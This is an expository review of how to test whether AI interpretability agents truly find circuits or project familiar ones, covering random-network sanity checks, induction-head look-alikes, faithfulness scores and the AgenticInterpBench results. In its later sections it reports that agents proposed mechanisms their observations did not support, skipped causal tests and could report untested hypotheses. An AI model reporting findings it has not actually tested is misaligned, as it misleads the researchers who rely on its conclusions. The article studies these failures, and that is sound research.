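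The best published example comes from biology. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested AI agents on multiple-choice questions about genes, including versions with no data. With the real gene names, Claude and GPT agents answered 85% of these versions correctly. With the names disguised, Claude agents got 22% and GPT agents 20%, about the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

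Those figures exclude one question, which the agents still answered correctly 80% of the time without data or gene names. They recognised the study from its background description and recalled its main finding. An interpretability agent could likewise recognise GPT-2 small from its 12 layers of 12 heads, or IOI from any sentence that contains two names and repeats one.

The same researchers deleted the gene a question was about. The agents checked the other three options in the data, found that none fitted, and picked the missing one. A reviewer who withholds the results for one head could run into the same problem if the agent can see the rest of the circuit and work out which role is left.

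If an agent answers worse when names are disguised, that doesn't prove it was projecting, because names also carry legitimate information. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) asked language models to predict numbers from a few examples, with and without the real names of the variables. With five examples, real names improved the predictions in 93 of 100 combinations of model and dataset. Names helped most when data were scarce, so an interpretability agent that has run only a few experiments may also legitimately do better with them. Replacing layer numbers with codes also hides which components could have influenced which others. Telling the agent whether a component is early, middle or late would restore some of that information.

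*LLM-ACES* (2026) uses this kind of disguise in a system that looks for equations in data. It replaces the names of known physical and biological systems with generic labels like $x_0$ and $x_1$, so the language model has to work from the numbers. Numbers from a well-known equation may still be recognisable, though, and so may a well-known attention pattern.

### Running the agent on a model with nothing to find

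An untrained network has learned no circuits, so if an agent reports a name mover in one, the report is wrong. We can detect this error without a known correct circuit to compare the report against.

Researchers first used this idea on *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to have influenced a classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either throughout the network or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. A map that hardly changes can't reveal much about what the network learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the result depends on the images. Two common methods passed the test when the images contained several objects, only one of which determined the right label. The test therefore needs inputs for which a trained and a random network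 should produce visibly different explanations.

Language models have since produced convincing explanations of random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to split the internal activity of trained Pythia models, and of copies with random weights, into features. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each feature, and the team scored each explanation by how well it identified the tokens that activated the feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, explanations of the random copies scored about as well as those of the trained models.

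These explanations weren't necessarily false. A random network still passes along information about which token it received, so it can contain a feature that responds to one particular word. Features from random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while features from trained models became less token-specific in later layers. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the explanations then scored close to chance. So the scores measured something real, but it was often a property of the text rather than something the model had learned.

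In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the target model unchanged. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of an agent that designs its own experiments. A proposed version would go like this:

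1. Make several random copies of the target model, either by drawing new weights with the same mean and variance as the originals or by shuffling the weights within each matrix.
2. Give the agent the same task, tools and list of components as for the trained model, and make "no identifiable role" an acceptable answer.
3. Count how many components it says have a learned role, such as name mover or induction head. Don't count descriptions like "responds to this token", which may be true.
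4. Compare the count with the one for the trained model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a formula for such comparisons. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard methods found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish. If $T$ is the count for the trained model and $T_b$ the count for random copy $b$ out of $B$, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T\}}{B + 1}$$

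If the agent assigns learned roles to 14 of 20 components in the trained model, and to fewer than 14 in each of 20 random copies, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one copy reaches 14, the p-value is 2/21, or about 0.095. Running the agent on the 20 random copies would take nearly as many tool calls as Haklay and colleagues' whole replication study, assuming it makes calls at the same rate as their agent.

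*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also shows why comparing with chance isn't enough. The paper describes simple classifiers trained to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an older language model. The classifiers beat chance at every layer, but a statistical test could not distinguish them at any layer from classifiers trained on 100 random copies of BERT.

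A fully random model is an easy test for an agent because the model won't complete the Mary and John sentence sensibly. An agent that notices this has good reason to report that there is no circuit. Projection is more likely when the model does the task and some of the evidence fits the familiar account.

Randomising a single head in a trained model would be harder to spot. Suppose the reviewer gives new random weights to head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, a well-known name mover. The model should still do the task, since it lost little performance even when Wang and colleagues knocked out all its name movers. If the agent still reported that 9.9 was a name mover, it couldn't have based that answer on evidence from the head. On an unfamiliar model, the reviewer could randomise a head that the agent had already explained with confidence, check that the model still does the task, and ask the agent to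 explain the head again.

### Evidence can change an answer without improving it

An agent could pass all of these tests and still be wrong about the target model. Karvonen and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript of another model's behaviour and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. In some runs, the agent could also use one of three tools that read the other model's activations. The tools' output changed the agent's predictions, helping in some cases and misleading it in others, but overall the agent was no more accurate than with the transcript alone. Agents based on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave similar results.

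The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. The tool that describes activations in ordinary language produced an explicit statement that the prompt caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The agent had to guess at causes from things that appeared together.

An interpretability agent that relied on attention patterns alone would have the same trouble with heads 10.0 and 10.7. Its answers would depend entirely on the evidence, and it would still be wrong about one of the heads. The swap test wouldn't catch the mistake, because the reviewer keeps only pairs that the agent can tell apart.

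## Which tests on the model separate a familiar circuit from a look-alike?

A test separates two explanations only if they predict different results. Many standard circuit tests don't separate a familiar circuit from a look-alike, because they show only that a part of the model matters, which would be true in either case.

### What a successful patch leaves open

Suppose an agent studies a new model on the Mary and John sentence. It replaces one head's output with that head's output on a sentence with other names, and the preference for "Mary" disappears. This could happen if the head is a name mover, but also if it only marks which name appears twice or only affects where a later head attends. The patch shows that the head carries information the answer depends on, but it doesn't identify that information.

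Setting a component to zero shows even less, because the model may need it for reasons unrelated to the question. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gives an example in which Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, had to pick the right capital city from two options. Yavuz selected the 12 neurons (single units inside the MLPs) that seemed to matter most. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased and new questions. An agent could easily have reported these 12 as "capital-city neurons" on this evidence.

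But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with ones recorded on questions about other capitals, the margin barely changed. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so they probably didn't carry information about which city to choose. Zeroing them removed an almost constant signal that the rest of the computation relied on.

In a second experiment, three models answered questions with an unstated middle step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from the simpler question about the middle step into the full question. In most cases the models then answered with the middle step ("France" instead of "Paris"), which never happened with random neurons. The chosen neurons may carry the middle step, but part of the effect was disruption, because values from an unrelated question also typically removed 85%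 to 92% of the margin. An agent that patches from only one kind of source wouldn't detect this disruption.

### An induction head, or a head that looks 49 back?

The usual test for an induction head is to run the model on a block of random tokens followed by the same block again. If the block is 50 tokens long, each token in the second copy last appeared 50 positions earlier, so an induction head attends 49 positions back, to the token that followed that earlier appearance.

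An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. If the test input is a random 50-token sequence repeated once, that token is 49 positions back throughout the second copy. A head that always attends 49 positions back, whatever the tokens are, therefore passes the same attention test. If this head also copies the token it attends to, it raises the logit of the correct next token and passes the copying test too. Ablating either head would hurt the model's predictions, so ablation doesn't separate them.

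Changing the block length to 30 does. The token that an induction head needs is now 29 positions back, while the fixed-offset head still looks 49 back. (The test should start with about 20 unrelated tokens, or the fixed-offset head will sometimes have nothing to look at.) A duplicate-token head, which attends to the earlier copy of the current token itself, makes a third set of predictions:

| Hypothesis | Looks back, block of 50 | Looks back, block of 30 | If the earlier copy of the current token is a different token |
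|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | 49 | 29 | Stops attending to the token after it |
| Fixed offset of 49 | 49 | 49 | Still looks 49 back |
| Duplicate-token head | 50 | 30 | Stops attending to it |

An agent can use the last column to separate the first two hypotheses without changing the block length. The duplicate-token head and the induction head attend to positions only one token apart, which is hard to see in a picture of an attention pattern, so the agent should use the actual distances.

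Running more sequences with a block of 50 would not help. He, Wu and colleagues give the general reason in *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026). They prove that an experiment which is sure to establish a true claim about a mechanism needs, on average, at least

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

trials, where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error. $D$ measures how much information each trial gives for telling the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. If both mechanisms predict exactly the same results, $D$ is zero and no number of trials is enough.

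Suppose, using invented numbers, that with a block of 30 tokens, an induction head's strongest attention falls 29 tokens back in 90% of sequences, and a fixed-offset head's does so in 5%. If the head is an induction head, $D$ is about 2.4, and the lower limit on the number of sequences needed for a 5% chance of error is only about 1.3, so a good choice of test can matter far more than the amount of data.

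Tools often run just one version of the test. An example in COAI Research's documentation repeats a block of random tokens and lists 14 "potential induction heads" that score above 0.3. This is a sensible first filter, and running it again with other block lengths would take very little extra work.

### Where positional look-alikes come from

Models do learn positional shortcuts when their training data allow it, though a head with an offset of exactly 49 would be a strange coincidence in an ordinary language model. Kawata, Song and colleagues studied such shortcuts in *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025), using sequences in which a trigger token appears twice and the model must repeat whatever followed it the first time. In training, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger always equalled the number between the answer and the second trigger, so the answer was always at the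 halfway point.

For example, with 10 filler tokens before the first trigger and 10 after the answer, the first trigger is at position 11, the answer at 12 and the second trigger at 23. A model can find the answer by matching the trigger, as an induction head does, or by looking at position 12 because it is halfway to 23. Both methods give the right answer on every training sequence. With 5 filler tokens before the first trigger and 15 after the answer, the second trigger is still at 23, so the halfway method still looks at position 12, but the answer is now at 7.

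For a simplified one-layer transformer, Kawata and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on how varied the training sequences are. They measured this with

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell \, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

where $q_\ell$ is the share of sequences with $\ell$ filler tokens in each place. If all sequences have the same length, $R$ is 1. If lengths from 10 to 19 are equally common, it is about 0.14. When $R$ is low enough, the model learns induction and handles the changed sequences. When it is too high, the model fails on some of them. The threshold gets lower as the number of possible trigger tokens grows.

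The proof covers a simplified form of training with very few steps, though experiments with standard training showed a similar change. An agent should take positional look-alikes most seriously in small models trained on rigidly formatted sequences, which are common in interpretability research.

### What the block test still misses

Heads that pass with several block lengths may still differ from one another. Saanum (2025) found that induction heads generally use the words before the current token to choose between several earlier occurrences of it. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was given a phrase from Shakespeare seven times in a row, its induction heads spread their attention over the repeats in different ways. A block of distinct random tokens repeated once can't reveal such differences. A sequence such as P A B … Q A C … P A could, because a head that uses context should attend to B, while a head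 that matches only A should attend equally to B and C, apart from any effect of distance.

The test also doesn't show how a head finds its target. The illustrated tutorial *Induction heads* explains that an earlier head can influence either the induction head's keys or its query, with the same result. Corrupting the earlier head's output separately at two positions would distinguish these mechanisms. If the earlier head influences the keys, the damage should come from corrupting its output at the position of B, where it has written "the token before this one was A". If it influences the query, the damage should come from corrupting its output at the current position.

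### When there is no attention pattern

State-space models have no attention patterns, but researchers can compute something similar. Writing out a Mamba layer's update rule over the whole text, with $A$, $B$ and $C$ as before, and ignoring the part of the output that depends only on the current position, gives

$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{t,j} = C_t \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{t} A_k\Big) B_j$$

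The number $\alpha_{t,j}$ measures how strongly the input at position $j$ affects the output at position $t$, so a table of these numbers can be used in place of an attention pattern. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) introduced this approach, and *LaTIM* (2025) gives a related breakdown of how tokens affect one another in Mamba and Mamba-2.

These weights need careful interpretation because they can be negative and don't have to add up to one. Each $x_j$ also mixes in neighbouring tokens through the convolution. In the Mamba model where Wang, Ge and colleagues found induction, the key layer stores each pair one token late, so the strongest weight should be 48 tokens back with a 50-token block and 28 back with a 30-token block. An agent that accepted only 49 for the 50-token block would wrongly reject induction. The useful evidence is that the distance shrinks by 20 tokens when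 the block is shortened by 20.

A simpler test works on any architecture. The agent changes one earlier token at a time and records how the logit of the expected next token changes. Changing either A or B in the first copy should affect that logit if the model uses induction, but only changing B should affect it if the model copies from a fixed offset. This test measures the behavior of the whole model, so the agent would still have to patch individual layers to find where the matching happens.

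### Problems with faithfulness scores

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers neutralise the rest of the model, because each method gives the circuit different inputs. They may replace the signals from outside the circuit with zeros, averages over many prompts, or values from another prompt (*resampling*).

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often ablation scores lead researchers to prefer the worse of two circuits. They altered published circuits without changing their size, scored the results, and then tested the circuits on new prompts. On Greater-Than, the score favoured the circuit that did worse on the new prompts in 4.4% of pairs with resampling ablation and 53.4% with zero ablation. When zero ablation favoured the wrong circuit, that circuit was worse by 25.5 percentage points on average. But when the published IOI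 circuit was one of the pair, zero ablation favoured the worse circuit in only 3.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for mean ablation.

On four published tasks, the same mistake occurred with circuits from automatic search methods, in 13% to 24% of pairs even under resampling. Most of these mistakes were small, with average losses of one or two percentage points. Geng and colleagues then restored some of the model's original signals outside the circuits for 100 persistent mistakes. This reversed 96 of them, which is good evidence that the artificial surroundings were part of the cause. However, their standard for which circuit is better also runs circuits in isolation, under resampling, so it isn't free of the same problem.

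The score also depends on which connections the test keeps. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that a circuit's accuracy could appear as much as 85 percentage points higher if the test kept every outgoing connection of the selected components instead of only those in the circuit.

*Pruning* methods remove as much of a model as they can while keeping its performance on one task, and they can find circuits that the original model doesn't use. In small transformers whose weights are mostly zero, pruning has found circuits of about 30 nodes for the nonsense task of predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's.

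Pruning has also found a wrong method for a sensible task, in which the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people mentioned. All the pruning prompts paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person mentioned. Many circuits did this, and they almost always failed when both people had the same gender, while the original model was still right about 81% of the time.

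### How causal scrubbing can pass a wrong hypothesis

*Causal scrubbing* tests more detailed hypotheses about what information each part of a model uses. It replaces a part's activity on one input with its activity on another input that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right, and checks whether average performance falls.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a tiny model that should return 1 if its two input bits differ and 0 if they match, but always returns the first bit. To test the false hypothesis that the model returns the second bit, scrubbing keeps that bit and picks the first at random.

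| Input | Right answer | Model's answer | Model's error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average error is 0.5 both before and after scrubbing, so the hypothesis passes perfectly. Scrubbing raised the error on two inputs and lowered it on two others, and the changes cancelled. The mistake is visible in the error column, which is why the same write-up recommends checking individual inputs as well as the average.

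This model is no better than guessing, but cancellation can also happen in a better one. Another model in the write-up adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and mistakenly adds 2 to the total. Its average error is 2, compared with 6 for random answers. The false hypothesis that it ignores the last number passes because the average error doesn't change in the test. Cancellation is more likely when a model performs its task badly, so agents should be especially careful with small or partly trained models.

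Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two algorithms that compute the same function. If an agent claims that part of a model sorts a list, the test may confirm this without showing which sorting method the model uses. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the translation between them can be. A match is informative only if the translation is fairly simple, and there is no agreed rule for how simple it has to be.

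### Several circuits can pass the same test

Even if a familiar circuit passes a faithfulness test in a new model, a different circuit might pass too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) checked this exhaustively in small networks trained on simple logic tasks. It found many circuits that performed a task perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each one.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit that performs IOI, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, but both chose the right name every time. Across 20 such searches, 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

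They also found a circuit with only three connections that chose the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to head 10.7, then to the output. In the published circuit, head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the name it attends to. The small circuit gives this head no information about where to attend, so it probably attends to all the words and lowers a name's logit each time the name occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" ends up with the higher logit. If this is right, the circuit solves the task by a different method from the published one, and calling it the IOI circuit would be a mistake.

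These results partly reflect a lenient test. A circuit passes if it scores the right name above the wrong one, even if nothing else in its output matches the model's. When Chen and colleagues instead required circuits found with one pruning method to match the model's full set of probabilities, the lowest overlap between runs rose from 6% to 34%.

Circuits that look different can implement the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits looked specialised, but each worked about as well on the other kinds of token. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers that copied under one cue and recalled memorised answers under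 another.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found less agreement when it varied researchers' choices, such as the ablation method, metric and prompt wording. The resulting circuits were more alike than random circuits of the same size, but their behavior was almost uncorrelated. So it is unclear how often different circuits for one task are versions of the same mechanism.

It seems clear that an agent should look for a rival circuit before it reports a familiar one. It could use a search like Chen and colleagues' to find a second circuit that passes the same tests, then look for inputs on which the two produce different outputs.

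### Checking a label on ordinary text

Labels from human researchers need the same checks as labels from agents. The doubtful previous-token label for head 2.6 in Pythia-160M came from a published human analysis of IOI. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them, so the true rate is probably between 34% and 50%.

A figure of 42% is too low for an unqualified label, but far too high for chance, since most texts offer many other tokens to attend to. The next step would be to check where the attention went in the other 58%. If it mostly went to the first token, where attention often goes when a head is inactive, then "a previous-token head that is sometimes inactive" might be a fair description. If it went to something more specific, such as the last noun, the head probably has a different function that often happens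 to involve the previous token.

An agent can run this check on any label that predicts an attention pattern, without knowing the right answer. It should decide beforehand what share of samples must show the pattern for the label to hold. The check covers only where the head attends, not what it outputs.

### Exchanging one head for another

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a score for an agent's grouping of heads that doesn't need a published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. For each pair of heads, they exchanged the QK parts, which determine where the heads look, and separately the OV parts, which determine what they write. They measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities on 40 examples and defined the distance between the heads as

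$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{QK}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\Big)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares two probability distributions by measuring how far each is from their average. Its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is zero if the exchange changes nothing.

They then calculated a *silhouette score* for each grouping. For one head, this is

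$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. The score for the whole grouping is the average over all heads. It is near 1 if the groups are tight and well separated, and negative if heads are mostly closer to another group than to their own.

| Grouping | IOI in GPT-2 small | IOI in Pythia-160M |
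|---|---|---|
| Published by experts | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Agent, average | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Agent, best run | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| One-shot system, average | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| One-shot system, best run | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Random | −0.28 | −0.24 |

In GPT-2 small, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the experts' groupings (a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 is perfect). In Pythia-160M there was almost no relationship (0.03). The correlations for the other three tasks ranged from 0.32 to 0.51. The score may work badly on Pythia-160M, or the published groups may be partly wrong, which is plausible given the doubts about head 2.6.

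The score can't detect a wrong label, because it doesn't use the labels. If an agent correctly grouped GPT-2 small's three name movers but called them induction heads, its score would be the same. The score could still detect one form of projection, in which an agent gives the same familiar label to heads that do different things. But backup heads could make two heads look more alike than they are, by compensating for the damage caused by exchanging them.

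### Predictions fixed in advance

An agent can make a familiar label easier to test by writing down what it expects before each experiment. The agents that Khan and colleagues tested already have to state, when they plan a causal experiment, what result they expect if their hypothesis is correct. But their instructions don't require them to state what a rival hypothesis would predict. An agent that suspects an induction head could correctly predict that disabling the head will hurt copying, and still not have ruled out a head that attends at a fixed offset.

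A better plan would include the rivals' predictions and leave out any experiment on which they all agree. For the claim that a head is a name mover, it might look like this:

| Experiment | Name mover | Negative name mover | Head that passes on a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the head's direct effect on the logit of "Mary" | Raises it | Lowers it | Little effect |
| Patch in its output from a sentence with new names in the same order | Favours the new name | Works against the new name | No change |
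| Patch in its output from a sentence that mentions the same two people in the opposite order | No change | No change | Favours "John" |

The experiments in the last two rows distinguish a head that carries a name from one that carries a position. In both, the agent should measure the head's direct effect on the logits as well as the model's final answer, because other name movers may keep supplying "Mary".

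The plan also needs numerical pass marks. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a claim clearly fails if it misses a mark set beforehand, whereas researchers can quietly weaken a claim that never had one. He et al. show that a casual reading of the numbers can mislead. They tested claims that a small set of heads carries the answer in more than a given share of cases. When the true share was half a percentage point below that threshold, simply comparing the observed share with the threshold accepted the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

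They then used a stricter statistical test on seven language models. Before the main experiment, they registered each claim and a predicted range for the number of interventions needed to test it. The test confirmed 220 of 223 claims, and 89% of these stayed within the predicted range. So advance registration is practical for circuits in models of up to 7.6 billion parameters. But the claims were about which heads carry an answer. Claims about what a head does would need their own predictions, like those in the table.

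Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind on the published IOI account in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They added "Mary was happy" to the usual sentence, between the trip to the store and the gift of the drink, so that both names appeared twice. An algorithm that eliminates repeated names would then have none left to choose, but GPT-2 small still ranked "Mary" above the other name about 89% of the time. The simple description of the algorithm was therefore incomplete, although a new search on these sentences found all the same heads and 92% of the same connections.

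On these sentences, the isolated circuit favoured "Mary" over "John" by an average logit gap of 2.72, compared with 2.12 for the full model. The circuit suppressed only "John" because isolating it had cut off the paths that would have carried the information that "Mary" was repeated too. An agent that tested only the circuit would have wrongly concluded that the published mechanism handles these sentences even better than the full model does.

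Correct predictions about behaviour don't establish a mechanism. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that certain attention patterns predicted which models would apply a grammatical rule to new kinds of sentence, even though causal tests suggested that the patterns worked against the rule. An agent could therefore use such a pattern to predict a model's behaviour and still be wrong about the pattern's role. At least one of the predictions the agent makes in advance should be about the effect of changing the component.

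## How do agents fare when the mechanism is known by construction?

If researchers build a model to carry out a known program, they can check an agent's explanation against that program. On models like these, agents usually name a component's general role correctly, but the best of them earned only 59% of the available marks for describing what each component does. None of the models in these tests was built to look like a famous circuit while working differently, so the results don't show how often projection causes the agents' errors.

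### From a program to a transformer

The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what a transformer can do. *Elementwise* operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. *Select-aggregate* operations average the values from selected positions, as an attention head does.

One example program, frac_prevs, gives at each position the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For "x a c x" it returns 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. It marks each token 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks up to each position.

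Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns such programs into transformer weights, without any training:

1. It draws the program as a graph with one node per operation.
2. It lists the values that each operation could produce.
3. It turns each elementwise operation into an MLP and each select-aggregate operation into an attention head. The selection sets the head's QK part, and the averaging sets its OV part.
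4. It assigns these blocks to layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, so that variables can't interfere.
6. It fills in the weight matrices.

The compiled frac_prevs model uses one MLP to mark the x's and one later head to average the marks. Its residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 hold the input and 2 hold the results of these steps.

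Unlike trained models, compiled models have mostly zero weights, and their variables never share directions. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained more natural networks to have the same causal structure as the compiled ones. They paired each component of the compiled model with one in the new network. During training, they patched both components of a pair in the same way and rewarded the new network for matching the compiled model's answer.

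That isn't enough on its own, because components without a match could also do some of the work. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for this,

$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \mathrm{IntInv}(M, b, s, V)\big)$$

where $V$ is a component of the new network $M$ that has no match, $y_b$ is the right answer for input $b$, and $\mathrm{IntInv}$ is the network's answer on $b$ when $V$'s output comes from input $s$. The network avoids the penalty if swapping that output never changes its answer. They trained their 16 main models until every swap in the validation data gave the intended result.

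The resulting weights look much like those of an ordinary trained network, but the answer key is incomplete. A component outside the circuit can still add a constant that the network relies on, so setting that component's output to zero may hurt the network's performance. The swaps also constrain only a head's output, so in principle a head could produce the right output with a different attention pattern from the one in the program.

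### The benchmark and the agent

Khan and colleagues turned 84 of these networks into a test for agents, called AgenticInterpBench. They traced each of the 163 components in the circuits back to the program and wrote down its role. The benchmark leaves out IOI, which an agent might remember. Each component also has one of five tags:

| Tag | Kind of component | What it does | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
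| Mapper | MLP | Transforms the value at each position | 72 |
| Combiner | MLP | Merges two or more signals | 33 |
| Indicator | MLP | Detects a property and gives a yes-or-no signal | 15 |
| Aggregator | Attention head | Summarises several positions, for instance as a count | 32 |
| Router | Attention head | Copies content from one position to another | 11 |

Their agent, HYVE ("Hypothesize, Validate, Explain"), receives the list of components and five examples of the model's inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. For each component, it writes and runs code to observe the component's behaviour, proposes a hypothesis, and tests it with a causal intervention such as patching. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent can propose another, up to three in total. Finally, it tags and describes every component and states what task the model performs.

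Khan and colleagues ran HYVE with four language models:

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Description score (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded the descriptions, and each description received the lower of their two grades. These grades agreed fairly well with human grades.

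The tag scores are less impressive than they look. Someone could get 64% of the tags right without running anything, by calling every MLP a mapper and every attention head an aggregator. Qwen barely beat that score, and Claude beat it by 15 percentage points.

Task accuracy isn't good evidence about the mechanism either, because the agent can often work out the task from the five examples and is instructed to trust them if they conflict with the mechanism it found. The description score is the most relevant to projection, because it depends on what each component does.

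### Where the explanations went wrong

One of the researchers checked whether the agent's hypotheses about 17 components from 10 tasks followed from its own observations. A hypothesis scored 2 if the observations fully supported it, 1 if they supported only part of it, and 0 if it ignored or contradicted them. GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini each averaged 1.94, with 16 fully supported hypotheses and one partly supported. Qwen averaged 1.41, with only 7 fully supported. It often started from a true but general observation and added a specific mechanism, such as a rule about position or a role for a particular neuron.

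Qwen's habit is very close to projection, although the mechanism it adds isn't necessarily a well-known one. The stronger models rarely did this, but one case in 17 is compatible with a true rate of up to 27%. Most of the tasks also have no well-known circuit that might prompt the error. Even a hypothesis that fits an agent's observations can be wrong, especially if the observations are vague.

In one of the partly supported cases, the target was an MLP that detects words common in spam, such as "offer" and "free". The agent had observed only that the MLP was strongly and steadily active, mostly because of a few neurons. It proposed that the MLP detects spam patterns by gathering information from earlier tokens, which an MLP can't do by itself. It planned to patch the MLP at spam words and disable one neuron, which could show that the MLP matters but wouldn't test the claim about earlier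 tokens.

Tests that covered only part of the hypothesis were a more widespread problem. Two people rated whether each planned test would properly test the hypothesis, again out of 2. GPT-5.4 scored 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71. The raters agreed only modestly, so small differences mean little.

For example, one plan for testing the averaging head in frac_prevs was to replace its output with its average value and check whether the damage depended on the fraction of x's. This would show that the head contributes to the fraction, but not whether it attends to all earlier tokens equally or mainly to the x's. One final description had the head attending more to the x's, but in the program it attends to all earlier tokens equally. Printing the attention pattern would have revealed the error.

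GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run, often because of ordinary programming mistakes. If HYVE runs out of attempts before it confirms a hypothesis, it keeps the latest one as a tentative explanation and uses it in the final description. An agent that guessed a famous mechanism could therefore report it without a successful test.

Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic, often skipped the causal test. Khan and colleagues ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 31 of the tasks, giving it the same information as HYVE but no required workflow. It ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. It still described the task correctly in 77% of cases, as often as HYVE did with the same language model, but its tags and component descriptions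 were worse.

### How much do the experiments add?

Khan and colleagues also ran HYVE without its observation stage, and then without its validation stage. Each cell below shows the description score, followed by the share of tasks described correctly.

| Language model | Full agent | Without observation | Without validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 / 63% | 0.47 / 59% | 0.45 / 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 / 75% | 0.50 / 57% | 0.51 / 65% |
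| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 / 83% | 0.52 / 73% | 0.53 / 69% |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 0.25 / 25% | 0.21 / 23% | 0.24 / 24% |

Both stages helped Claude and Gemini. GPT-5.4's component descriptions hardly changed, perhaps because its code failed so often that the experiments added little.

The comparison lacks an agent with neither stage. The agent in each version could still learn something from the model, either by observing it or by testing it. Without a score for a closed-book agent, it is unclear how much of the 0.46 to 0.59 came from experiments and how much from informed guesses. Guessing should work quite well here, because the circuits have 1.94 components on average. If a model outputs the running fraction of x's and its circuit is an MLP followed by an attention head, each part could be doing only a few things.

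### An arithmetic circuit in a real model

Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on Llama-3-8B, an open Meta model trained on ordinary text, using sums of the form "A+B+C=" for the model to complete. They started from a circuit described in *All for One* (2025), which reports that the model does the meaningful computation late and only at the last token, after a few middle layers have brought in information from the other tokens. The paper came out after the reported training cutoffs of the three language models tested, so it probably wasn't in their training data. That data could still have included the general idea that attention heads fetch information from earlier in the text.

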